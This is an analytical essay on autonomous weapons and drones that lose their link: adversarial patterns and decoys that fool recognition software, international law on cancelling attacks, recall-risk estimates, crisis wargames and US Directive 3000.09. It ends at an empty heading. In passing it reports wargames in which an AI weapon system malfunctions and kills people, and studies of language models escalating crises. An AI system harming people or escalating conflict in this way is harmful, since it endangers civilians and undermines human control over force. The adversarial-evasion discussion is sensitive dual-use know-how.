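Both printed-pattern experiments used small sets of images and YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, so an army's current software may do better. The experiments also measured how well a pattern hides an object, so they don't show that an enemy could make a car look like a tank.

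### When one trick works on every copy

People make different mistakes, whereas copies of a program tend to make the same one. If a new decoy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling any given crew, and ten crews judge it independently, three will attack it on average, and the chance that all ten do is about one in 170,000. If ten drones run the same software, and the decoy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling that software, the average is still three, but there is a 30 per cent chance that all ten attack decoys and a 70 per cent chance that none do. A commander who needs at least one hit on an air-defence battery before aircraft arrive would much prefer the crews.

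The difference between crews and drones is smaller in practice. Crews who have read the same bad briefing tend to make the same mistakes, and identical drones see a decoy from different angles and in different light. In the car experiment, the confidence of 0.38 was an average over results that varied widely, so the software still recognised some of the cars. The failures of drones running identical software are therefore strongly correlated, but they don't always happen together.

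A trick that fools one recognition program can also work on another that its designer has never seen. In simulations by Wang, Lau and colleagues, a pattern designed for a general car detector cut the confidence of a further-trained version of that detector from 0.96 to 0.36. Against a smaller detector with a different design, the same pattern only cut confidence from 0.66 to 0.55. An army could therefore make a salvo harder to fool by mixing unrelated recognition programs in it, but it would have to test and maintain several. Using drones from different manufacturers offers little protection if their software is based on the same freely available model.

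The damage depends on how long the trick keeps working. If an army launches 40 drones a day and a quarter of them meet a new decoy that always fools them, it loses 60 drones before an update on the sixth evening. Human crews who noticed the trick at the end of the first day would lose ten. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Ukrainian operators, for example, had spotted conspicuous dummy weapons close to real ones that were much better concealed. A crew that hears this can start looking beyond the obvious launcher that afternoon. For software to do the same, somebody has to collect examples, retrain it, test it and load it on to every drone.

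### What goes missing with the link

Phil Haun, who flew an American A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, went back in 2010 to question witnesses at six places he had struck. His account in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) shows how much a pilot's judgement depended on other people.

On 8 April 1999, a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles west of Pristina. Haun flew over and saw that they were refugees. A Predator drone then spotted three armoured vehicles nearby, and after its report reached him by radio, he destroyed one, a self-propelled gun. On radar, a column of refugees can look much like a column of troops. The correction came from a second observer with a different view, and nobody can pass such a correction to a weapon that is out of contact.

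Information can also be out of date. Haun found that intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike. In May 1999 he bombed a barn after seeing fresh earthworks and muddy tracks leading to it, in a village where intelligence had reported tanks. The clues were correct, but the tanks had left the day before. The farmer had since moved in 60 sheep, a tractor and a car. He and his wife were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit, and they escaped into the woods. A radio link did not prevent the strike because nobody at the other end knew that the tanks had gone, but it could have carried a warning if somebody had found out in time.

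The third loss is evidence that something went wrong. An FPV drone's video often shows its crew what it is about to hit, and pilots over Kosovo guessed that a target was a decoy if it disappeared when struck. When a drone flies out of contact and doesn't return, it may have destroyed a launcher, hit a plywood copy, crashed or been shot down, and its owner cannot tell which. The engineers then have no examples to use in correcting the software. A reconnaissance drone can look for the wreckage later, if jamming allows and someone knows where to send it. Even a human attacker may never find out, though, and Haun believed for 11 years that he had destroyed Serbian armour in that barn.

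### How defenders of these weapons reply

Haun argues that when targets are rare and weapons plentiful, it is better to waste some bombs on decoys than to let real targets escape. This argument is stronger for a $500 drone than for an aircraft's bombs, but it depends on what the decoy costs. Volunteers in western Ukraine eventually made dummy anti-tank missile launchers for about $26 each, so an enemy could set out 19 of them for the price of one drone. One decoy maker told Ukrainska Pravda that careless use teaches the enemy to scout more thoroughly before firing. A weapon without a link can't request more scouting, so carelessly placed decoys may keep fooling it after they stop fooling people.

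Another reply is that people also fall for decoys, as the Kalibr missiles and the Patriot claims show. Modern War Institute notes that jamming and air defences force both armies to rely on cheap drones with poor video, so a moderately good decoy is hard to spot. False signals fool people too. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task in a command post at Pokrovsk was to make a fake radio call for the Russians to overhear.

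A working link does not guarantee that a drone will avoid decoys. In January 2026 a Russian drone struck a mock-up of an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video* presents this as a trick that worked on a drone with a satellite connection. But SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* reports that the Russian unit described the target as a training mock-up when it posted the video, so the decoy may have fooled nobody.

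Defenders can also fit several types of sensor, since a disguise that works against one may not work against another. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, tested this with a drone that carried an infrared camera, a camera that separates many colour bands, and one that measures the polarisation of light, which depends partly on surface material. Their 3,726 sets of images show camouflaged vehicles, including metal and plastic tanks, that fill about 0.02 per cent of the picture. The software normally accepts a target when at least two sensors detect it, and accepts a detection by one sensor only if its confidence is above 0.75.

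Each sensor alone found between 52 and 62 per cent of the vehicles, and the combination found 70 per cent. Of the combination's detections, 90 per cent were correct, compared with between 87 and 92 per cent for single sensors. In this test, extra sensors made vehicles harder to hide but did not make false alarms rarer. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the software had already learned this sort of camouflage, whereas an enemy would try something new.

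Finally, engineers can update the software between sorties. The TNO results support this, since retraining recovered nearly half of the performance lost to camouflage. But engineers can't make the update until somebody has recognised the trick, and the new legal review that the ICRC asks for would delay it further.

These replies deal mainly with wasted weapons and missed targets. Extra sensors should protect civilians somewhat, because an enemy would have to make a bus resemble a troop carrier in heat and material as well as in shape. They would not help if spoofing had moved the search area, or if a convincing decoy stood beside an apartment block. An update protects only people in the path of later sorties. Human crews also make mistakes, which is relevant to the third outcome, but a crew in contact can at least be told that the convoy is full of refugees.

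The drone's low price is a good reason to accept the risk of decoys in an empty valley or on open sea, where a fooled weapon destroys only itself and the decoy. It does not justify that risk in a town, where residents may bear the loss. By choosing where to place decoys there, the enemy partly decides which street the weapon hits.

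## What is lost when an attack cannot be called off

Even if nobody deceives a weapon, its commander may learn after launch that it should not attack. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, such as a hospital, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under customary law, states outside the treaty have a similar duty, which the ICRC describes as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

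### Must an attacker keep the ability to stop?

Lawyers disagree about what this duty means once nobody can stop the weapon. Jensen thinks it applies until launch. Before then, the attacker has to keep checking the attack and call it off if it becomes unlawful, but nobody can cancel a missile or a shell in flight, and armies have long used both lawfully. He quotes Horowitz and Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They wrote that the essence of a projectile weapon "is the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch". On this reading, a commander who launches a drone without a link does not break the rule merely because nobody can recall it.

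The ICRC thinks commanders have to collect and assess information up to launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It argues that instructions given in advance can't be enough, because the duty to cancel an attack would then have no purpose. A commander who has limited the weapon to a small area and a short time may therefore still have to do more. The ICRC also says that an army choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to take the one that its user can stop quickly.

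What the duty requires depends on when feasibility is judged. If a bus drives into the search area while the link is down, the operator can do nothing, so the duty requires nothing. But if the commander could have used a weapon with a working link, it was feasible an hour earlier to keep the ability to stop the attack. The ICRC has the better argument because Article 57 separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. This isn't a general ban on giving up recall, which would make ordinary artillery unlawful. But an army does need a reason to give up recall, and jamming is a good reason only if it would also have defeated the alternatives.

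Jensen is closer to the ICRC than his reading of the rule suggests, because he also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using either outside information or evidence that the weapon gathers itself. A drone that has lost contact has only its own evidence. It might detect a red cross on the roof of a vehicle, but it could hardly detect that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. Jensen thinks nothing in the nature of these weapons prevents them from complying, but a drone without a link can comply only when its sensors can detect the reason to stop.

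### When commanders want a weapon back

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, then the US commander there, said that the attack began at 2:08 a.m. and that the charity reached an American officer by phone at 2:20. Headquarters did not realise the mistake until 2:37, by which time the aircraft had stopped firing. An onboard fault had cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages, but the crew could still talk to troops on the ground by radio. A faster response from headquarters could therefore probably have saved some of the victims, but it could not have done so if the weapon had been out of contact.

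A soldier can surrender within seconds, so a message from headquarters will usually come too late, but an operator who is watching may be able to stop the attack. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, Ukrainian drone crews were dropping explosives on a Russian soldier in a trench when he began pleading with the camera by gestures. The Wall Street Journal reported that they stopped and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone to Ukrainian lines, which he did. The crews needed live video to see his gestures, so an abort code alone would not have saved him. If a whole garrison agrees to lay down its arms at noon, however, the attacker may have hours to send a short abort message to every weapon in the area.

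News of a ceasefire can also fail to arrive. On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop attacking. The next day U-853 torpedoed an American coal ship off Rhode Island, killing 12 people, and on 7 May U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland. The commander of U-2336 said he never received the order. Nobody knows whether U-853 received it, because American warships sank the submarine with everyone aboard on 6 May. Better communications might have saved all three ships if the commanders had obeyed the order.

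An order to stop fighting also works only if the recipient accepts it as genuine. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer on the Philippine island of Lubang, saw leaflets in 1945 announcing Japan's surrender and took them for a trick. He fought on until 1974, when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. A weapon that obeyed every ceasefire message would have the opposite problem, because the enemy could stop it by sending a false one.

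A working communication link lets a government stop an attack very late. On 24 June 2025, hours after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran began, Israeli jets were on their way to retaliate for an Iranian missile launch. President Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home and spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and Israel limited the attack to a radar site. Drones flying 1,500 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour would have been in the air for more than eight hours, and without a link Israel could not have recalled them. To keep the ceasefire, it would have had to tell Iran where to shoot them down.

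### How the risk grows with time

Suppose that in any hour there is a 2 per cent chance that something happens for which a commander ought to call off the attack. The rate is invented, and the real one would vary greatly from place to place. If it stays constant, the chance that at least one such reason arises during t hours is:

Chance of a reason to call off = 1 − 0.98ᵗ

The chance that a reason to call off the attack arises is 0.5 per cent over 15 minutes, 11 per cent over six hours and 77 per cent over 72 hours. Multiplying this by the chance that the link is down gives the chance of a missed recall, in which such a reason arises but operators cannot reach the weapon.

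| Time in operation | Reason arises | Missed recall, link down 5 per cent of the time | Missed recall, link down half the time | Missed recall, no link at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 6 hours | 11 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 6 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 72 hours | 77 per cent | 4 per cent | 38 per cent | 77 per cent |

How long a weapon operates can matter more than whether anyone supervises it. A drone that searches for 15 minutes with no link has a 0.5 per cent chance of missing a recall. A supervised vessel on a three-day patrol has a chance nearly eight times as high, even though its link works 95 per cent of the time. To match the drone's figure, the vessel would need a link that worked 99.3 per cent of the time.

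A weapon can also be impossible to recall when people have chosen its target. A drone sent to a refinery 1,250 kilometres away at 180 kilometres an hour flies for about seven hours. At the same hourly rate, there is a 13 per cent chance that a reason to call it off will arise on the way, even though people picked the refinery days before. The rate should be lower for a refinery than for a truck on a road used by refugees, but a ceasefire would be a reason to call off either attack.

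The multiplication is only a first estimate. It treats jamming and changes on the ground as unrelated, but both are more likely in heavy fighting, so the true risk is higher than the table suggests. Short gaps in the link lower the risk, because an operator who regains contact after ten minutes can still call off a weapon that has not yet found a target. A single four-hour blackout is therefore much worse than 24 separate ten-minute gaps, even though the total downtime is the same. The risk ends when the weapon makes its last attack or a timer shuts it down.

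The average number of missed recalls can be misleading because a ceasefire applies to every drone in flight at once. Suppose 40 drones without links are on six-hour flights and a ceasefire is the only possible reason to recall them. If there is an 89 per cent chance that no ceasefire begins and an 11 per cent chance that one begins while all 40 are still flying towards their targets, the average is between four and five missed recalls, but the actual number will be either zero or 40. After 40 explosions, a government may find it hard to persuade its enemy that it launched the drones before the ceasefire.

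### Are shells and ballistic missiles any different?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armies have always used weapons they could not call back. The table applies the same rate of 2 per cent an hour to five examples. The times for the shell and the two missiles are rounded.

| Weapon | Longest time after launch | Chance that a reason to call off arises | What fixes the point of impact |
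|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1 minute | 0.03 per cent | Aim point chosen by people |
| Anti-radar homing missile | 5 minutes | 0.2 per cent | Radar chosen by people |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 30 minutes | 1 per cent | Aim point chosen by people |
| V2U drone | 1 hour | 2 per cent | Software searching an area |
| Harpy NG drone | 9 hours | 17 per cent | Software searching for radar signals |

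The reply is sound for short flights. If a drone loses its link 20 seconds before it hits a tank that its pilot has locked on to, the commander has given up no more control than a gunner does by firing a shell. The reply is much less convincing for the Harpy NG, which can stay in the air several hundred times as long as a shell.

A shell's fixed aim point also gives the commander only one place to check. If a bus stops a kilometre from that point after launch, the shell still lands where the gunner aimed, but a searching drone may fly to the bus.

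The ballistic missile is the most awkward example for critics of these weapons, because it cannot be recalled either and a nuclear one could kill more people than any drone. But governments allow very few people to order a nuclear launch, partly because it cannot be undone. It is hard to see how that precedent supports taking less care with a weapon that searches for nine hours than with a missile that flies for half an hour. Conventional missiles are a fairer comparison because they do far less damage, although their planners still choose the target.

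*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares four anti-radar weapons to separate the effect of autonomy from that of design. The American HARM, a homing missile, attacks a radar that people have selected, while the Harpy finds one for itself. Each can attack only once. The other two are hypothetical reusable drones that hunt radars, only one of which needs approval before each attack. All four could use the same sensor and software, so a flaw in the software might be equally likely in each, but it could do far more harm in the reusable drone that attacks without approval.

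### How much harm one fault can do

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do after it starts to go wrong and before a person can correct it. It depends on how the weapon is armed, what it attacks, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long correction takes. By this measure, an intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs is far more dangerous than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

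Suppose a reusable drone carries 12 small bombs, and a fault makes it attack the wrong kind of vehicle every ten minutes. If an operator has to approve each attack, they can refuse the second after seeing the result of the first. Without a link, the drone can use all 12 bombs in just under two hours. Twenty drones with the same fault could make 240 wrongful attacks in that time. Scharre worries about many copies of the same weapon for this reason, and because large numbers of an army's weapons could attack its own troops.

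Testing may not reveal a software fault. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The engineers knew about the line, but testing had not shown how crossing it would affect the software.

Scharre's argument is about what could happen, so an army can't use it to estimate how often it will happen. He believed that autonomous weapons generally did not exist when he wrote, and his evidence comes largely from aircraft, cars and software. He also admits that a supervisor may not notice a failure until after it has occurred, and can then only limit the damage. The argument is weakest for a small drone that destroys itself in its first attack, because the potential damage depends mainly on how many the army launches before somebody discovers the fault.

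If the weapons are out of contact, their operators may be slow to discover an error. Sauer (2021) warns in *Stepping back from the brink* that autonomous systems might operate incorrectly for some time without anyone noticing. In a war, that means more wrongful attacks. In a crisis between two countries not yet at war, a government may also first hear from its opponent that one of its own drones has sunk a ship, and may falsely deny it.

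### Can leaders still stop a crisis?

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American depth charges hit the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain could not reach Moscow or other ships in the area. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts how close he came to firing a nuclear torpedo. Accounts commonly credit another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, with opposing the launch. Losing contact made the captain more dangerous, because he could not find out whether a war had begun. But the people on board could still argue about what the explosions meant before firing, and a weapon programmed to return fire would have fired without that check.

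The following year, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline so that their leaders could talk directly. A hotline helps leaders agree to stop, but each must then be able to reach the forces already on their way.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a wargame in which players could choose different settings for AI-enabled and autonomous forces. Some used the settings to show resolve, as a government might by putting its troops on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

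RAND calls the study exploratory, and its findings about escalation come from one wargame. A single game can reveal how a crisis might go wrong in a way the game's designers hadn't anticipated, but it can't show how likely this is, or whether crewed forces would have done better in the same scenario. The machines in such a game also behave as its rules dictate. The game is better evidence about speed than about lost links, because if two machines exchange fire within a second, even a perfect link doesn't give their commanders time to intervene.

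Later games offer some evidence about what people choose. Keating played in one at Stanford's Hoover Institution in the autumn of 2025, where teams of staffers and China specialists advised the Chinese president during a standoff over Taiwan. They could switch on an AI system, 95 per cent accurate in tests, that would coordinate a fleet's defences and open fire by itself. All the teams kept it in a mode that required a human order before firing, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script that Keating describes, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, and China and the United States came close to war.

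The teams' choice suggests that people who work on security policy value the ability to stop a weapon, at least in a game. They might choose differently if they had already lost ships to jamming. The designers wrote the malfunction into the story to see how players would respond, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail.

Other games address related questions. Breaking Defense (2024) describes one about the South China Sea in which both the United States and China had large uncrewed forces, and notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link works. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human players with language models in a US-China crisis that included an accident involving an AI weapon set to fire automatically. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports games from 2023 that randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI; the players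 had at least ten years' experience in national security. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and concludes that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

None of these experiments isolates the loss of recall. To do that, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, giving some players weapons they could call back and others weapons that were identical except that they could not be called back. Without such a test, the claim that weapons without a link make crises more dangerous rests mainly on reasoning and a few historical cases.

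That reasoning has persuaded some people who favour the weapons. A US commission on AI expected well-designed autonomous weapons to bring substantial military and even humanitarian benefits. But the commission also warned, as the Arms Control Association notes, that their unchecked global use risked "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judges that the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation.

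### Cheap losses and threats that nobody can withdraw

Uncrewed weapons may also make crises easier to control. A government that loses a drone has no crew to avenge or rescue, so it can choose not to respond. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he stopped a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due because it would have killed an estimated 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

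The case supports the argument about losses, but it also shows the value of being able to change one's mind. The argument applies when somebody shoots down a drone, not when a drone sinks a crewed ship. Leaders may also send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a crew, which gives the other side more occasions to respond. The restraint that comes from losing a drone rather than a crew doesn't require the drone to be out of contact, so an army can have it and keep recall as well.

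A bolder argument is that the inability to call off an attack can prevent a war. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Keating describes a 2019 paper in which Horowitz applied this idea to the Cuban crisis. President Kennedy could have programmed ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the blockade line, without waiting for his order. Even if Soviet leaders doubted that he would risk a nuclear war, they could not then have relied on him to back down.

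The threat works only if the opponent knows about it and believes it. Nobody can tell from outside whether a ship's software still lets its captain intervene, whereas a steering wheel thrown out of a car window is easy to see. Horowitz himself doubts that leaders would readily make such a commitment, because militaries value "informational awareness and control over decisions" so highly in a crisis.

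The harm from accidents may also outweigh the benefit of stronger deterrence. Suppose the automated blockade has a 95 per cent chance of deterring a deliberate challenge, compared with 80 per cent for ships under human command. Suppose also that 50 harmless vessels come near the line, and the software has a 0.5 per cent chance of firing on each. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is then 22 per cent, more than the 15-point gain in deterrence. With only five harmless vessels it would be about 2.5 per cent, and a government that considered a mistaken attack and a deliberate challenge equally bad might accept the risk. Such a threat is therefore most plausible in an empty stretch of sea with a clearly announced boundary.

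A threat that nobody can withdraw is also better at deterring an opponent from acting than at making one stop. A government that can recall drones already flying towards an invading fleet can offer to do so if the fleet turns back. If the drones have no link, the fleet's commander has less reason to turn back, because they will keep coming either way.

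## What US policy requires when contact is lost

The United States does not forbid its armed forces to use weapons they cannot recall, but regulates them through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The 2012 version contained a rule about lost communications, which the 2023 version dropped. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a third version.

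### The rule that disappeared

In 2012 the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels to make sure that, if communications became poor or failed, the weapons would engage only targets an authorised operator had already selected. A drone that lost its link could finish attacking a truck its pilot had picked, but could not select another one itself. The requirement did not apply to missiles fired from crewed aircraft.

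The 2023 directive has no such rule, either in its statement of policy or in its criteria for reviewing new weapons. In the official announcement *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported that the core of the directive "remains unchanged" and attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. None of these reasons accounts for the rule's removal, which the department does not appear to have explained publicly.

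The most likely explanation is that the rule was largely redundant. A drone designed to search for new targets after it loses its link is not intended to attack only targets an operator has selected, so it does not count as semi-autonomous. The old rule also did not ban such weapons outright, because an army that wanted one that broke the rule could ask senior officials for approval, as it could with an autonomous weapon.

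Even so, the deletion made a difference, because the old rule governed how a weapon was designed, while the definition depends on how people intend it to work. Suppose a drone's software can search for targets, but the army means to use the drone only against targets that its operators have picked. In 2012 the designers had to make sure that losing the link could not start a search. Under the 2023 text, the drone does not need senior review as long as nobody intends it to work autonomously in any mode, and only the general duty to minimise failures guards against an accidental search. The 2012 version also stated in one sentence what a jammed drone must not do, whereas since 2023 engineers have had to work this out from several provisions.

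### What the 2023 rules require

The most important of these provisions limits time and place. In 2012 the Department of Defense required weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe that matched the intentions of the commander and operator. In 2023 it added a geographic area and other relevant "environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that cannot stay within these limits has to end the engagement or get more input from its operator. Without a link it cannot get that input, so it has to end the engagement.

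But losing the link does not by itself trigger this duty. Suppose a commander sends an approved autonomous drone to search four square kilometres for 30 minutes, and jamming cuts its link after three. The directive allows the drone to keep attacking for the remaining 27 minutes if it stays inside the area. If evacuees drive in after ten minutes, the drone has to stop only if the commander's constraints cover that event, and it can stop only if its sensors detect the evacuees. The policy therefore comes close to the case for limits set before launch, but it sets no maximum search area or duration.

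The directive defines failure as a loss of intended function, and both versions list degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes. The 2023 version also requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work against adaptive enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test programme that included neither jamming of the link nor decoys would probably not meet that requirement.

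A new sentence in the 2023 definition of failure requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but not to cut the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". This wording therefore does not require a weapon to stop whenever it loses contact just because stopping is safest. It also does not specify how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier example of heavy jamming, weapons that stopped gave up 72 of 90 lawful attacks, while weapons that continued made eight wrongful ones. An official could defend either result under this wording.

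The department comes closest to requiring recall in its ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons. One principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It doesn't specify who or what must do this, so a drone that detects its own fault and disarms itself might comply. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

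### Senior review and the urgent waiver

A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, even in only one of its modes, needs approval from three senior officials both before formal development and before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

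Reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon keeps to its limits, and that the plan for using it takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. No criterion deals specifically with what the weapon does when it loses its link, though a reviewer could raise the question under several of them.

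The main exemptions from this review are for semi-autonomous weapons and for operator-supervised weapons that defend people, vehicles or vessels against incoming objects. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming, are also exempt.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A war in which jamming is bringing down most of an army's drones would be an obvious case. The underlying rules would still apply, so the weapon would have to allow for human judgement and keep to its limits of time and area, but it is possible that no one outside the programme would have checked that it did.

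The 2012 waiver clause expressly left the legal review in place. The 2023 clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on these waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. According to a summary by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI policy, Congress must be notified within 30 days of any waiver and told the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration. Congress would therefore learn of a waiver only after the Pentagon had granted it, and perhaps after the weapon had been in combat for several weeks.

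### Four weapons under the 2023 rules

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon doesn't need review if it is only for semi-autonomous use, if an earlier approval covers it, or if another exemption applies. Four examples show how much the need for review depends on what the weapon is designed to do when its link fails.

**A drone homes in on a chosen tank.** The operator locks on to one tank, and jamming cuts the link during the last kilometre. The drone is semi-autonomous because the definition explicitly includes terminal guidance towards a target an operator has selected. It needs no senior review, and the 2012 rule would also have allowed it to carry on. Neither version requires that the operator be able to call it off. If the tracker switches to a neighbouring tank, the drone has failed, but it is still semi-autonomous because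 the category depends on what its users intended.

**The same drone looks for any tank of that type after losing its link.** A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon used this term in 2012 but did not define it until 2023. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. The operator has therefore not selected what this drone will attack, so the drone has an autonomous mode. It needs senior review even if crews expect to use that mode only once in a hundred flights. Adding the mode to an existing drone through a software update also requires approval, and field commanders may not make the change on their own authority.

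These two drones can be harder to distinguish than they seem. Suppose an operator selects a column of six tanks at a crossroads, and the drone attacks whichever it reaches first after losing contact. The software has chosen one tank, but from a group the operator picked, so the drone is still semi-autonomous. If a seventh tank of the same model has since joined the column and the drone hits that one, it has attacked a target nobody selected, although its camera may have shown exactly the same picture. The software cannot directly identify the tanks the operator selected, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as their position and the time since the last sighting. This evidence becomes less reliable the longer the drone is out of contact.

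A warship's crew can switch off its Phalanx gun on board, so jamming the radio makes little difference. A launcher on a separate uncrewed vessel is a harder case, because an operator supervises it by radio while it protects the warship from missiles. The 2012 exemption covered only defences on board the crewed ship. The 2023 version also covers "networked defense", which includes weapons whose supervision depends on a link.

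The definitions seem to limit what such a launcher may do when the link fails. Its design must let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists degraded communications and jamming as causes of failure. A launcher that holds its fire when it loses contact should qualify for the exemption from senior review, but one designed to keep firing when nobody can intervene probably should not. The navy could reply that the definition requires only a sound design, and that a robust link with a backup is enough even if an enemy sometimes breaks both. That argument is reasonable for a rare breakdown, but not for a launcher designed to fight unsupervised.

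The reviewers might still approve the second launcher, because there may be no civilian aircraft within range and the navy could lose the ship if the launcher holds its fire when missiles are seconds away.

A drone that loses contact might circle until its operator reconnects and picks a target, and land or disarm itself if its battery runs low first. This drone is semi-autonomous, and it does what the directive requires of a weapon that needs more input from its operator. If its designers added an instruction to attack the nearest radar after ten minutes without contact, it would behave the same way for the first ten minutes, but it would need approval from senior officials before development and again before it entered service.

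| Weapon | Category in 2023 | Senior review in 2023 | Senior review in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone homing in on a chosen tank | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Drone that searches for any tank of that type after losing its link | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| Separate launcher that defends a crewed ship and holds its fire without a link | Operator-supervised | No | Yes |
| The same launcher, set to keep firing without a link | Autonomous, probably not operator-supervised | Probably | Yes |
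| Drone that waits for contact | Semi-autonomous | No | No |

Only the result for the ship defence changes, and that is because of the wider exemption, not the deleted rule.

### Does the directive ban anything?

Two people who helped write the policy read it as a procedure rather than a prohibition. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive in 2023, has stressed that it does not require a human in the loop. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, holds that it bans no type of weapon but sets out which ones need extra scrutiny. The flow chart supports them, since even a weapon that has no link and searches for people could in principle pass the review. The directive does forbid developing or fielding a weapon that needs approval and has not received it.

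In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not use that phrase, and it allows for weapons that pick their own targets once activated. The statement could be true if being in the loop only means launching the weapon, but that definition would also cover the Russian crew that launches a V2U.

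Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, thinks the directive restrains too little for another reason. He argues that the semi-autonomous category is so broad that a weapon in it can do nearly everything an autonomous weapon does and still not need senior review. His objection is compatible with Horowitz and Scharre's argument, which is about the weapons that do go through review.

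The directive's text partly supports him. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Their crews must follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The directive sets no minimum for that probability. The wording is almost the same in both versions.

How well such procedures work depends heavily on flight time. Suppose a crew fires a missile at a warship 300 kilometres away, and the missile takes 20 minutes to arrive. At 30 knots, the ship could by then be anywhere within a circle of about 1,080 square kilometres. With one civilian ship per 100 square kilometres, that circle would also contain about 11 civilian ships, and if the missile has no link, its software has to identify the target among about a dozen ships. If the warship is only 30 kilometres away, the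 missile takes two minutes, the circle shrinks to about 11 square kilometres, and the average number of civilian ships in it falls to about 0.1. At that distance, good aim and timing can ensure that the seeker detects the right ship.

The Pentagon can answer that the crew chose an individual ship and the software only recognises it. This is persuasive if the software can distinguish that ship from others of its class. If it can recognise only the class, the missile is in effect searching for a type of target, which an operator cannot select for a semi-autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition. That definition is stricter on this point than the version Gubrud first criticised.

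The definition of target selection also changed. In 2012 it was the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement. The new wording makes it somewhat easier to argue that software which picks one ship out of 12 has selected it. But the semi-autonomous category still allows software to identify "potential targets", so a lawyer for the missile programme could argue that the software has done only that. The service running the programme is the first to document that a weapon is exempt from review, so this uncertainty probably leads to fewer reviews.

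### The update ordered in June 2026

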